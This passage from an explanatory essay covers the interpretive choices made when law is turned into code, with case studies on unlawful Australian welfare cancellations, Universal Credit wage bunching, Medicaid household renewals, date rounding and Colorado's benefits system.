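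Here a coder can follow the worksheet. Marks explains that Lawsky is mainly concerned with conflicts that no agency or court has addressed. She argues that legal actors should resolve them, so the code should flag the conflict and show the alternatives. This approach suits drafters and advisers but is harder to apply in a program that has to put one number on a tax return.

### Encoding exceptions

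Much of tax law consists of general rules with exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions. Lawsky (2017), in *A Logic for Statutes*, uses the section on deducting interest, which the judges in *Voss v. Commissioner* also summarised. For an individual taxpayer, it comes down to four lines:

```
R1. Interest on a debt is deductible.
R2. Personal interest is not deductible.
R3. Interest on a qualifying home mortgage is deductible.
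R3 beats R2, and R2 beats R1.
```

(Congress actually wrote R3 as a carve-out from the definition of "personal interest", with the same result.)

Lawsky recommends *default logic* for rules like these. In default logic, a general rule holds unless an exception overrides it. The reasoner accepts the conclusion of the strongest rule that applies, then works down the list, skipping any rule that would contradict a conclusion already accepted. For interest on a holiday charged to a credit card, R3 doesn't apply and R2 makes the interest non-deductible, so the reasoner skips R1. For mortgage interest, R3 applies and makes the interest deductible, so the reasoner skips R2.

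Most programmers would write nested if-statements instead:

```
if home_mortgage: deductible
else if personal: not deductible
else: deductible
```

The answers are the same, but the priorities now depend on the order of the lines, which reverses the order above. If a developer tests for personal interest first and counts a home loan as personal, the mortgage line never runs, and a homeowner who paid $12,000 in interest loses the whole deduction. In the default-logic version, the priorities have their own line, which a lawyer can read and dispute.

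Classical logic is even more awkward. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) explains that new information can never overturn a conclusion in classical logic, so the encoder has to write every exception into the general rule as a negative condition. Adding an exception then requires editing the general rule. *Catala* (2021) describes the Catala language, which is built on a form of default logic with priorities.

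With default logic, someone still has to supply the priorities between rules. *CUTECat* (2024) uses the example of a 20% income tax with exceptions for low-income households and large ones. If the special rates are 10% and 15% respectively, a large household with a low income of 10,000 owes 1,000 if the low-income exception takes priority and 1,500 if the large-household exception does. Nested if-statements apply whichever exception comes first, with no sign that there was another answer. In the logic behind Turnip, conflicting rules without a stated priority produce no conclusion, which is inconvenient but shows the encoder that a decision is missing.

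### Checking the structure

One way to find structural choices is to list every combination of atoms with its result, as in the table for Pulsifer. Three atoms give eight rows, but twenty give more than a million, so larger rules need software to search for the interesting cases. *CUTECat* automates this kind of search. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on how language models handle chains of exceptions, notes that some encodings also allow proofs that the rules are complete and consistent. Lawsky thinks simple testing would have exposed the problem with the 2017 credit, since no test taxpayer would have received it. A similar search on Pulsifer's reading would show that condition A never changes the result, but only if the encoding also covered how points add up.

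These searches show what the program does, but a person still has to judge whether the text supports it. Suffolk LIT Lab's *Representing Law as Code* observes that lawyers learn to apply law to particular facts, whereas an encoder has to apply it to all possible facts at once. A second reader is therefore likely to do better with cases than with code. The team can give this reader the legal text and a dozen sets of facts, and ask for the outcomes before showing the program's results.

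The cases should be ones where readings are likely to diverge, such as a defendant with only one of the three conditions or a household that is both large and poor. They should also include exact thresholds. Some illustrative pseudo-code in Merigoux's slides requires more than two years in a home, although section 121 requires "2 years or more". The actual Catala code a few slides later uses the correct threshold. Asking about a seller who stayed exactly two years would have caught the error. When the reader and the program disagree, the team has to ask the reader why, because the cause could be a bug, a misreading or a choice that nobody had noticed.

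## Encoding vague words and official discretion

A second reader with a dozen test cases can usually tell whether a program combines a rule's conditions correctly. Checking the program is harder when the rule contains "reasonable" or "undue", or uses "may" to leave a decision to an official. The drafter might have left the answer open on purpose, but the program still has to do something when it reaches the word.

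### Five ways to handle an open word

Suppose the legislature adds another invented sentence to Mara's rule:

> A claimant who misses an appointment without giving reasonable notice may lose a week's payment.

Mara has an appointment at nine. Her son wakes at seven with a fever, and at 7:30 she phones to say she can't come. The developer has five basic options.

| Option | What the program does | Mara | What the finished system shows |
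|---|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold | requires 24 hours' notice | loses a week's payment | a number that isn't in the statute |
| Ask the claimant | offers a box marked "I gave reasonable notice" | ticks it and keeps her payment | the statute's phrase on a form, and a stored "yes" |
| Use a proxy | checks whether she cancelled through the agency's app | loses a week's payment, because she phoned | a data field that the statute doesn't mention |
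| Send the case to an official | stops until someone decides | probably keeps her payment | a queue of cases and a decision with a name on it |
| Leave the word out | stops a week's payment after every missed appointment | loses a week's payment | nothing |

A threshold is easy to administer, treats everyone alike, and lets claimants plan around it, but it disadvantages people in unusual circumstances. Whoever picks the number also decides which mistakes the agency will make. A one-hour limit, for example, would spare Mara but also excuse someone who could easily have called the day before. The bankruptcy teams made this kind of choice when they replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the poverty line.

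Asking the claimant also takes little work, but it leaves the legal question to the person with the least help. This favours confident people over scrupulous ones. Mara, for example, might well doubt that ninety minutes is reasonable and leave the box empty. Asking for a fact, such as when she called, is better, although the developer then needs one of the other options to interpret the answer.

A proxy lets the agency use data it already holds. The app probably gives the right answer for most people, but its mistakes always affect the same group, people without a smartphone. Someone has to check a sample of cases by hand to learn how often it is wrong.

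An official can take account of a fever at seven in the morning, and of things nobody thought of when writing the code. But the agency has to pay officials' salaries, and decisions take longer. Results are also less predictable for claimants, since another official might think Mara should have found a babysitter.

Leaving the word out takes the least work and is the hardest choice to spot, because a reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Whether the omission helps or hurts claimants depends on the word. Dropping "reasonable notice" hurts them, but ignoring "may" in Mara's original rule helped them, because the developer paid everyone who passed. The Imperial College team at least made its assumption of "good character" explicit in its program.

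Agencies can also combine these options. The program could accept any notice of 24 hours or more and send the other cases to an official, so nobody would lose money before a person had looked at their case. This is probably the best default for penalties.

### "Must" becomes "may" in Australia

Unemployed Australians must look for work, attend appointments and complete other tasks to receive income support. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, sets the penalties for those who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the software. Contracted employment service providers report missed tasks, and another agency, Services Australia, decides on financial penalties.

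People who collect five demerits in six months enter a "Penalty Zone" if Services Australia judges them capable of meeting their requirements. Their first failure in the zone costs them one week's payment, and the second costs two weeks' payment. After a third, their payment is cancelled, and they must go four weeks without income support and apply again.

*Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the first of two reports by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, describes a change to section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act. The section had said that the department's secretary "must" reduce or cancel a person's payment if they had persistently failed to meet requirements and had no reasonable excuse. An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may". In its explanatory memorandum, the government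 said this gave flexibility not to cancel a payment where a penalty would have no practical effect or was otherwise inappropriate, for example when a person misses a morning appointment but attends later that day.

The process stayed the same. A Services Australia official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, recorded the failure. The software then cancelled the payment automatically. In simplified pseudocode, the old rule and the new one look like this:

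```
# Before 8 April 2022 ("must")
if persistent_failures and not reasonable_excuse:
    cancel_payment()

# From 8 April 2022 ("may")
if persistent_failures and not reasonable_excuse:
    wait for an official to decide whether to cancel
    if official decides to cancel:
        cancel_payment()
```

When a statute says an official "may" do something, it can leave open how often the official should do it. An if-statement acts every time its conditions hold, so a developer encoding "may" has to add an input for the official's decision and make the program wait for it. Without that step, the program will act in every case that meets the conditions, as if the statute had said "must".

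This was a failure to update the system after the law changed. The automatic cancellation matched the subsection on 7 April 2022 but no longer did on 8 April. Officials took part in every case, but they answered only the old question about an excuse and did not separately consider the new one.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, between April 2022 and July 2024. The IDM trade report *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives 9,642 people, almost certainly because the footnote mark "2" after "964" in the first Ombudsman report was mistaken for a digit. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the provider-run service. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor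 literacy.

### Why nobody changed the code

DEWR told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to better reflect existing practice, so staff neither planned nor made any changes to the process. Its policy team assumed the lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic. The lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording would do, and later said the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

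Services Australia came closest to identifying the problem. In April 2021, while the bill was still a draft, it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". Four days later, after a discussion, DEWR repeated in an email that the bill would support existing processes without changing them. The Ombudsman found no record of further concerns.

The agencies had some support for their view, because the explanatory memorandum also indicated that processes would not change. An official who has discretion to cancel may lawfully do so in most cases, but must consider each person's circumstances, and here nobody did. As the Commonwealth Ombudsman notes, Australian courts haven't settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and the Act lets computer programs make some decisions on the secretary's behalf. That uncertainty doesn't justify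 this system, because it had no step for exercising the discretion.

DEWR's routine tests checked the software against its business rules, the department's list of what the software should do. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), an independent review of the IT system, found that nobody could trace those rules back to the statute. The software could therefore pass its tests without following the law. The review also found no evidence that the system had ever contained a function for discretionary decisions.

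Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department received draft legal advice in March 2024 and stopped these cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman accepted that it may not have been clear in September whether to stop, but thought the draft advice was enough to act on.

Stopping the software was also difficult. In September 2024 DEWR paused cancellations under a different section, 42AM, which covers people who don't re-engage within four weeks of being told to. Another 45 people then lost payments that the pause should have protected. DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes, and Deloitte found too few controls to keep the automated processing in line with the new policy.

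### Putting the discretion back

DEWR accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations and reviewed the 985 decisions. It chose to compensate only people whose payments would have continued if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had made 651 recommendations for compensation, equal to about two-thirds of the 964 people, and 604 people had received an average of about A$1,445. If the reviewers applied that test faithfully, lawful use of the discretion would have changed the result for most of these people.

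The two-thirds figure is only a rough guide, because the reviewers worked years later from incomplete records. They also asked whether each person had suffered a loss, so they may have refused some people whose cancellation was wrong but caused them no loss. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called the scheme unfair because it left people to find old evidence about an error the agencies had made.

In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promised that human decision-makers would consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before reducing or cancelling a payment. The Australian news site The Point (2026) reported that the government was providing A$44 million to repair the framework, most of it for those decision-makers. That money covers much more than the cancellations described here, which came to fewer than 40 a month. For those alone, it would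 have cost very little to have an official who was already dealing with the person ask a second question.

In August 2026 the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that he expected cancellations under section 42AF(2) to resume in the first quarter of 2027. They are still on hold. On 26 October 2026 DEWR restarted two other parts of the framework, cancellations under section 42AM and suspensions for refusing suitable work. Before a suspension for refusing work, the software now requires the provider to declare that it is satisfied the person refused the work. This builds a human decision into the code, but providers can easily come to make the declaration without considering the case.

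The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, objected that DEWR had left questions about lawfulness and human rights unanswered. It said more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the returning rules in the year before the pause. The 2022 amendments also required the secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for automated services. DEWR postponed the framework after the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier unlawful debt-collection scheme. It consulted on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in October.

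### Officials are inconsistent too

Defenders of automation can reply that officials also decide badly, disagree with one another and often leave no useful record. The framework provides plenty of evidence for this. Provider staff decide whether a person had a "valid reason" for missing a task. If the person is in the Penalty Zone, a Services Australia official then uses the same list of factors to decide whether there was a "reasonable excuse". Between April 2022 and July 2024, officials investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone and overturned 27% of them. In three months of 2024, they assessed whether 3,820 people could meet the requirements their providers had set, and found that 51% could not.

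The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that providers' records about people were often minimal and generic, and that in the cases examined, the result depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves. The standard cancellation letter stated that the person had no reasonable excuse but did not explain why. In one of four recorded interviews that the Ombudsman's staff viewed, the official failed to mention the right to a review.

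These figures are good evidence of poor first decisions, but weaker evidence that two officials would disagree about the same facts. In 60% of the cases where Services Australia found someone incapable of meeting the requirements, the main reason was information the person had only just disclosed. Among the overturned failures, the most common explanations were medical conditions and confusion about the requirement. The official learned this by talking to the person, and a program working from the provider's file would have missed most of it.

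Deloitte argued for automation by comparing a detected error rate below 0.01% with 5 to 6.5% for manual data processing. The comparison doesn't help much here, because Deloitte counted 1,326 people affected by IT defects, left out the 964, and compared that total with a monthly caseload of more than 640,000 people, most of whom never faced a cancellation. Processing data is also a different task from judging whether a penalty is appropriate. For cancellations under section 42AF(2) after the amendment, the error rate was 100%, because no official made the required decision in any of them.

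Software is good at making officials follow a procedure. It can block the next step until an official has answered the question the statute requires and typed a reason, and it can store both. Officials could still give poor reasons, but the claimant and a reviewer would have something to challenge.

### Which rules can be coded

Some people conclude that agencies should code only determinate rules and leave the rest to officials. *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* (Surden, 2011) offers a basis for drawing that line. Surden argues that determinacy varies across legal contexts, and proposes an idealised model of determinate decision-making as a standard for measuring it. An age limit would come close to this ideal, much closer than "undue hardship" would.

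Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes argue in their New Zealand Law Foundation study that no rule can be turned into code without interpretation. The speed-limit experiment supports them, since the programmers had a posted number to work from but still had to decide what counted as one offence. On this view, sorting rules into codable and uncodable ones is misleading, because people will stop looking for interpretive choices in the rules they have labelled codable.

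Both sides are partly right, because a rule can be determinate in some cases and not in others. *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, an essay on how far law settles disputes, defines law as determinate in a case if only one result is consistent with the legal materials. An applicant who takes home 5,000 a month fails under all 32 programs for Mara's original rule, so the rule is determinate for that person but not for Mara, for whom the programs produce three different results.

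In *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, Capps (2025) tentatively concludes that vague words and permissive rules do not leave gaps in the law, so a judge deciding a hard case may still be applying law. He describes the opposite view as a broad scholarly consensus. If he is right, there may be a correct answer to whether Mara's notice was reasonable, but the developer would still have no way to compute it in advance.

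A policy of coding only determinate rules would not by itself have prevented the Australian cancellations. Under the old wording, cancellation followed automatically once the official had found no excuse, so that step was a good candidate for code. The policy would have worked only if someone had reclassified the step when "must" became "may", but DEWR's staff believed that nothing had changed.

A more practical test is to run a case through every defensible reading the team can list. If all the readings give the same result, the program can decide. If they differ, or if the result depends on an official's discretion, a person takes over. The applicant on 5,000 a month would get an immediate refusal, while Mara's case would go to an official. But the program could wrongly decide a case if the team overlooks a reading, as some of the bankruptcy teams did with "undue hardship".

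## Encoding time, units, amounts and missing facts

A team can only compare the interpretations it has listed, and it is most likely to leave out those that look like technical details. One such detail was whether 120 speed readings over the limit count as 120 offences. Another is the length of a month, which a developer usually settles by calling a standard library function. A lawyer is seldom asked whether the date it returns is legally correct.

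### Adding a month to a date

Section 121 of the US tax code, the rule on selling a main home, lets a widowed person keep the couple's $500,000 limit if they sell no later than two years after their spouse's death. If the spouse died on 29 February 2024, a program has to end the two years on either 28 February or 1 March 2026, because 2026 has no 29 February. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024) point out in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* that Java's date library rounds down to 28 February, while Coreutils, a set of basic command-line tools, gives 1 March. For a sale on 1 March 2026, the seller's limit is $250,000 if the period ends on 28 February and $500,000 if it ends on 1 March. Python's standard date module avoids the problem because it has no operation for adding months.

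Legal systems differ in how they round dates and count months. French civil procedure rounds deadlines down. Some European Community acts treated every month as 30 days, while India's Supreme Court held that a month varies in length for customs purposes. Monat and colleagues argue that where the law doesn't specify a rounding rule, choosing one amounts to interpreting the law, and anyone disadvantaged by the choice could challenge the agency in court.

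Rounding also breaks the rules of ordinary arithmetic. Two months after 31 March is 31 May. But a program that adds one month twice first reaches 31 April, which doesn't exist, so it ends on 30 May if it rounds down and 1 June if it rounds up. The order of additions matters too. Starting from 30 March and rounding down, adding a day and then a month gives 30 April, but adding a month and then a day gives 1 May. A developer who simplifies "1 month + 1 month" to "2 months" can change someone's entitlement without noticing.

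A one-day difference in rounding can also move a cut-off by a month. One test in the Catala version of France's housing benefits compares a date with the first day of the month in which a child turns two. For a child born on 29 February 2024, rounding down puts the second birthday in February 2026, so the cut-off is 1 February. Rounding up moves the cut-off to 1 March. Monat and colleagues found several ambiguities in this code with a tool that analyses a program under both rounding rules and reports where the results could differ. The tool can exclude comparisons that rounding never affects, such as whether a date falls on or before 15 March, because rounding only moves dates between the end of one month and the start of the next.

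Sometimes the law does give an answer, but it differs from the one a date library would produce. Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, works in monthly *assessment periods* starting from the date of the claim. Under the regulations, which appear in the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), if a person claims on the 29th or 30th of a month, their February period begins on the 27th, or on the 28th in a leap year, a day earlier than Java would start it.

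### Which period a wage belongs to

The Johnson case itself concerned wages. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) calculates each period's Universal Credit like this:

```
award = maximum amount - taper rate x (earnings - work allowance)
```

The *work allowance* is what people with children, or with a condition that limits their ability to work, can earn before their benefit falls. If they earn less, the program deducts nothing, and the unused allowance doesn't carry over. Regulation 54 required the earnings figure "to be based on the actual amounts received in that period".

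Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month, paid on the last working day. She claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. In 2018, 30 March was Good Friday and 31 March was a Saturday, so the last working day was 29 March. Her February and March wages therefore both fell in the period from 28 February to 30 March, and the next period had no wage.

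The cost is easy to calculate at current rates. According to *Universal Credit*, the government's online guide, the taper is 55p for every £1, and *Proposed benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027* gives a work allowance of £427 for people who get help with housing costs. These are the deductions for someone with Johnson's wage:

| | One wage in each period | Two wages, then none |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 0.55 × (472 − 427) = £24.75 | 0.55 × (944 − 427) = £284.35 |
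| Second period | £24.75 | £0 |
| Total deducted | £49.50 | £284.35 |

The bunched wages cost her £234.85, which is 55% of the allowance she couldn't use. People without housing help have a higher allowance of £710 and could lose up to £390.50.

In 2018 the taper was 63% and the judgment put the allowance at £192, so each loss came to £120.96. The judgment's calendar for an employee with a month-end payday shows four periods without a wage that year. Four losses total £483.84, close to the £500 a year that Johnson said she was losing. At today's rates, the total would be £939.40.

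The awards also varied widely. Katie Stewart, another of the four claimants, received £1,418 for one period and £219 for another. Erin Barrett fell about £1,800 behind with her rent. Claire Woods needed experience in the National Health Service (NHS) to become an occupational therapist, but the NHS pays on the last working day, so she took secretarial and waitressing work instead.

All this depended on which date the program used. The table shows which assessment periods the wages would have fallen in for an employee with the same periods as Johnson and a contractual payday on the last day of the month.

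| Date the program uses | 31 Jan to 27 Feb | 28 Feb to 30 Mar | 31 Mar to 29 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day the money arrives | January wage | February and March wages | none |
| Payday named in the contract | January wage | February wage | March wage |
| Month in which most of the work was done | February wage | March wage | April wage |

Only the first option bunches the wages. The UK tax authority, HMRC, which passes employers' payroll reports to DWP, had told employers in its guidance to use the second option and report the contractual payday even when they paid early because of a weekend or holiday. Following that guidance would have prevented the problem for this employee, though perhaps not for Johnson, whose contractual payday was itself the last working day.

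### A correct reading that was still unlawful

In *Johnson & Ors v SSWP*, decided by the High Court in January 2019, the claimants argued that the results were irrational and discriminatory. The judges themselves raised the question of what regulation 54 meant, and held that DWP had misread it. The regulation required a calculation "based on" the amounts received, not equal to them, and it concerned income "in respect of" the period. The judges concluded that DWP might have to adjust the figure where two months' pay arrived in one period.

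In June 2020 the Court of Appeal rejected that interpretation, "with some reluctance". Lady Justice Rose reasoned that regulation 54 also covers people whose income is truly irregular, such as a tradesman who receives a lump sum after months of work. Under the High Court's reading, it was unclear when such payments should be moved to another period. The words "based on" had a simpler explanation, since other regulations deduct expenses and pension contributions from the amount received. She also considered that the regulations were meant to let a computer calculate awards without an official's judgement.

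So DWP's software had applied the regulation correctly. The claimants still won on their original ground of irrationality, which allows an English court to overrule a decision that no reasonable authority could have made. Courts seldom find this test met. The Court of Appeal found it irrational for the minister to refuse to add an exception to the regulations. The bunching was predictable years ahead, claimants could do nothing about it, and it discouraged the work that Universal Credit was supposed to encourage. DWP's barrister accepted that the effect on these claimants was arbitrary.

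DWP's main defence was the cost of changing the software. One official estimated at least £7.35 million, and another put a complete rebuild at many hundreds of millions. Correcting a case by hand would take about an hour and a half. Rose did not accept that a program which already handled so many family and financial circumstances couldn't recognise a payday at the end of an assessment period.

Planning papers from 2012 suggest that officials came close to noticing the problem. One presentation explained that DWP would pay benefits early when the due date fell on a weekend, "much like in work". Rose found no evidence that anyone had told the minister how early wages would affect the calculation. In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers calls the double counting an arbitrary consequence of the computer system's design. That is a fair account of how the problem arose, but the design had become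 law, so fixing the code alone would have put DWP in breach of its own regulations.

The government therefore replaced regulation 61, which governs how DWP uses payroll reports, but left regulation 54 unchanged. Under *The Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020*, in force since 16 November 2020, DWP "may" count a payment in a different period when a monthly-paid employee has more than one in the same period. Software applies this "may" too, but here the automation benefits claimants. *Universal Credit and earnings*, an official guide, tells monthly-paid claimants that DWP will usually make the adjustment automatically. Earlier awards still needed correcting. In the Upper Tribunal's *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), a judge set aside four decisions from 2020 and sent them back to DWP.

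The Court of Appeal mentioned that possibly 85,000 claimants were affected, about 2.6% of the 3.25 million working households the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) expected once the benefit was fully in place. DWP's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) put the number at less than 1% of working claimants. Neither figure comes with a detailed count.

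The amendment doesn't help people whose employers pay every four weeks. They have 13 paydays a year, so one monthly period always contains two paydays, and their award falls or stops for that month. But every period has at least one payday, so they don't lose a whole allowance as Johnson did.

### A household or each person in it

Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, is a similar case about units. States run it under federal rules and must regularly check that members still qualify. MACPAC's *Increasing the Rate of Ex Parte Renewals* (2023) explains that a state must first try to confirm this from data it already has, and sends the person a form only if that fails. Officials call a renewal made automatically from existing data an *ex parte* renewal.

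On 30 August 2023, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid wrote to every state about an error in this step. CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023) describes systems that tested whole households when they should have tested each person. In simplified pseudocode, the difference looks like this:

```
# By household
if existing data is enough to renew every member:
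    renew everyone
else:
    send a form covering everyone
    if nobody returns it: end everyone's coverage

# By individual
for each member:
    if existing data is enough to renew this member:
        renew this member
    else:
        send a form about this member
        if nobody returns it: end this member's coverage
```

The letter gives the example of Maria, 35, and her four-year-old son John. Their household income is 200% of the federal poverty level, and their state's limits are 133% for adults and 210% for children. John qualifies on the data the state already holds, so the state must renew his coverage and send a form about Maria only. A household-level system sends one form for both, and if Maria doesn't return it, John loses his insurance as well. Mixed households like this are common, because most states set the limit for adults at or below 133% and the median limit for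 children is 255%.

In September, federal officials announced that 30 states had made this error, according to KFF, a health-policy research organisation. CBS News counts them as 29 states and the District of Columbia. The states made preliminary estimates that they had wrongly removed roughly 500,000 people in total, and CBS reports that these people regained their coverage. Becker's, a health-industry news site, reported more than 100,000 each in Nevada and Pennsylvania, which together is at least 40% of the total. Federal officials had no separate figure for children but called the number significant.

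The rule doesn't seem to have been ambiguous. A state must renew coverage "without requiring information from the individual if able to do so", and a related regulation requires it to provide Medicaid "for each individual" it finds eligible. A state may also ask only for information it needs for the renewal, and it needs nothing more about John. The National Association of Medicaid Directors, which represents the state officials, said that the issue had "not emerged previously". That is evidence that nobody, including the federal government, had noticed the error, but it doesn't show that the rule had a second defensible reading. In the terms used earlier, a state had a misreading if its developers thought the rule applied to households, and a bug if its code departed from a correct specification. The letter gives the cause as "incorrect systems programing or other operations", which could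 cover both.

The unit switches between the household and the individual from one step to the next, which may explain why so many states went wrong. Maria's and John's income counts together, but each has a separate limit. The state must decide on each separately, though it may announce both decisions in one letter. The decisions are not fully independent, because if Maria returns her form and it shows an income of 230%, the state has to reconsider John, who would then move to a children's programme with a limit of 250%. Storing all of this in one household record is sensible for the income step but harmful for the renewal step.

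CMS told the states to pause the affected terminations, restore coverage from the date it ended, and repair their systems. States that couldn't quickly identify which members they had wrongly removed had to restore coverage for the whole household. America's Essential Hospitals, a hospital association, reported that repairs might take several months. A year later, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Unwinding Watch*, states were still being asked to document by 31 December 2024 that their renewals complied.

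### Rounding amounts

Most rounding decisions change a result by pennies, but near a limit they can determine whether someone gets a benefit at all. Suppose another applicant under Mara's rule, which requires an income below 1,000, has two pensions of 499.40 and 500.40. The exact total is 999.80, so he qualifies. If the program rounds each pension to a whole number before adding them, it gets 999 and he still qualifies. If it adds them first, then rounds, it gets 1,000 and he does not qualify.

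Careful wording can settle how to round. Universal Credit treats savings between £6,000 and £16,000 as producing income of £4.35 for every £250 "or part thereof" above £6,000. Someone with £6,300 has one full block of £250 and part of another above that threshold, so DWP assumes an income of £8.70. Without those three words, a developer could just as reasonably count only full blocks, which gives £4.35, or calculate in proportion, which gives £5.22.

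Guidance can be ambiguous where the law is clear. The regulation deducts a percentage of all earnings above the allowance, so a claimant who earns £45.90 above it loses about £25.25. The online guide's phrase "for every £1" could mean that only complete pounds count, which would make the deduction £24.75. A developer who worked from the guide could therefore be wrong by 50p a month for a great many people.

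### When a fact is missing

A program also needs a rule for missing facts. Under the Universal Credit regulations, if HMRC sends no information about a job during an assessment period, DWP treats the earnings from that job as nil. Officials can depart from this default if they think the employer or a computer has failed to report.

The default initially favours the claimant. If a report of Johnson's £472 arrived a period late, DWP would first pay her £24.75 too much at today's rates. But in the next period the program could count two wages, and she would lose the same £234.85 as before. If someone notices that a report was late, the 2020 regulations let officials move it back to the period when she received the money.

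Few rules are this explicit. If the report of Mara's pension doesn't arrive, a program that treats a blank as zero counts her as meeting the income condition. One that reuses last month's figure of 1,040 before tax refuses her, and so does one that treats an unproven condition as unmet. A program could also use an average of past income, though averaging was central to the failure of Australia's Robodebt scheme. In SQL, a common database language, the comparison `income < 1000` is neither true nor false if the income is missing. Mara would therefore be missing from both the list of people below 1,000 and the list of people at or above it, so she might get neither a payment nor a refusal she could appeal.

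Making a field compulsory doesn't always help. When a French form asks for a date of conception, many applicants can only estimate it, and the program then treats the estimate as a fact.

The best default for a missing fact depends on who can correct a mistake and how much harm it does in the meantime. DWP can recover a small overpayment, but a family that loses its health insurance because a form went to an old address may not find out until someone needs a doctor. A program should at least store "unknown" separately from "zero" and "no", so that an official can find the cases in which it used a default.

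### Tests that expose these choices

An ordinary test case, such as a single person who claims on the 10th and has a complete file, would pass in nearly every system described here, so testers need less straightforward cases to find the interpretive choices.

| Test | Example | Sign of a hidden choice |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary dates | a claim on 29, 30 or 31 January; a spouse's death on 29 February | the result changes with the date library or rounding rule |
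| A moved payday | a month-end wage that arrives before a holiday weekend | one period has two wages and the next has none |
| A mixed household | a child who qualifies and a parent who has to return a form | the parent's missing form ends the child's coverage |
| Boundary amounts | savings of £6,250 and £6,250.01; two incomes that add up to 999.80 | the result depends on when the program rounds |
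| A missing fact | the same case with the income blank, then with zero | the program treats the two alike |
| A different order | John entered before Maria, then after her | the same family gets two results |

The last test finds programs that stop too early. If the code renews members one by one and stops at the first person who needs a form, John keeps his insurance only if he is listed before that person. Entering wage reports out of order, or adding a month to a date before adding a day, can reveal similar faults.

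Testers can sometimes find an error without knowing the right answer in advance, by changing a fact that shouldn't matter and checking whether the result changes. Johnson made this kind of comparison in her evidence to the Court of Appeal, where she said she couldn't understand why a person in identical circumstances should get so much more just for having claimed on another date. A tester could create two claimants with the same child, rent and wage, start one claim on the 15th and the other on the 31st, and compare their total awards over a year. With the 2018 calendar and rates, the claimant who started on the 31st would have received £483.84 less.

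The test has to cover at least two consecutive periods. A single period with two wages looks like a correct calculation for someone who earned more that month, and DWP defended it as one, but adding the next period reveals the loss. Even then, the program matches the regulation, so a developer who finds the loss can't simply correct the code, and someone with the power to change the rule has to see the result.

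## Who makes the choices, and with what authority

DWP's developers had to follow the regulation, but Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers routinely change rules without the authority to do so when they translate policy into code. She also argued that the public, elected officials and the courts cannot review the result. Because the altered rule applies to everyone in the system, it is in effect a new policy.

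### Colorado's 900 incorrect rules

Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS), which the state launched in September 2004 to handle Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits. She reports more than 900 incorrect rules from the launch to April 2007, citing the notes that accompanied each round of corrections. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Another turned away pregnant women for not being "in an approved facility". Some errors favoured claimants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify.

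CBMS also prompted caseworkers to enter whether an applicant was homeless and, if so, whether the person was a "beggar". No federal or state policy called for the second question. Citron imagines a 60-year-old woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks with her sister and then lives on the street. Federal law counts people as homeless for up to 90 days while they stay temporarily in someone else's home, and homeless people can get larger food stamp benefits. If CBMS classifies her as not homeless, she can't find out why. The caseworker may have entered the facts wrongly, the code may exclude anyone who has stayed with a relative, or the answer about begging may have counted against her.

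The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Its food stamp error rate was 7.4% in 2005, compared with about 2.9% before the launch and 5.5% nationally. In six months, one family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid. A Denver newspaper reported on the cancer patients in May 2005, but the correction didn't come until March 2007.

This is strong evidence that encoding can change the law, but weaker evidence about interpretive choices. No defensible reading of the statutes supports an income limit for those cancer patients, so most of the errors Citron lists are bugs or misreadings. Control of the system was also split between employees of two state departments, who wrote the policy into its decision tables, and a private vendor, EDS, which built the software that ran them. Citron adds that officials can be responsible too, because front-line staff develop their own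 practices where a policy is unclear, and a system may then automate those practices.

Citron's claim that nobody can review the result also needs qualifying. Auditors, journalists and claimants' lawyers drew attention to CBMS, and state staff then found and corrected the rules, though this took years. Citron answers that people looked because the failure was so large, and that a smaller one might have stayed hidden. The unlawful Australian cancellations, at fewer than 40 a month, support her view.

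### Officials and form designers

Someone other than the programmer often decides how to interpret a rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Recipients reported every fortnight, but the tax data often covered a whole year, so the system spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights.

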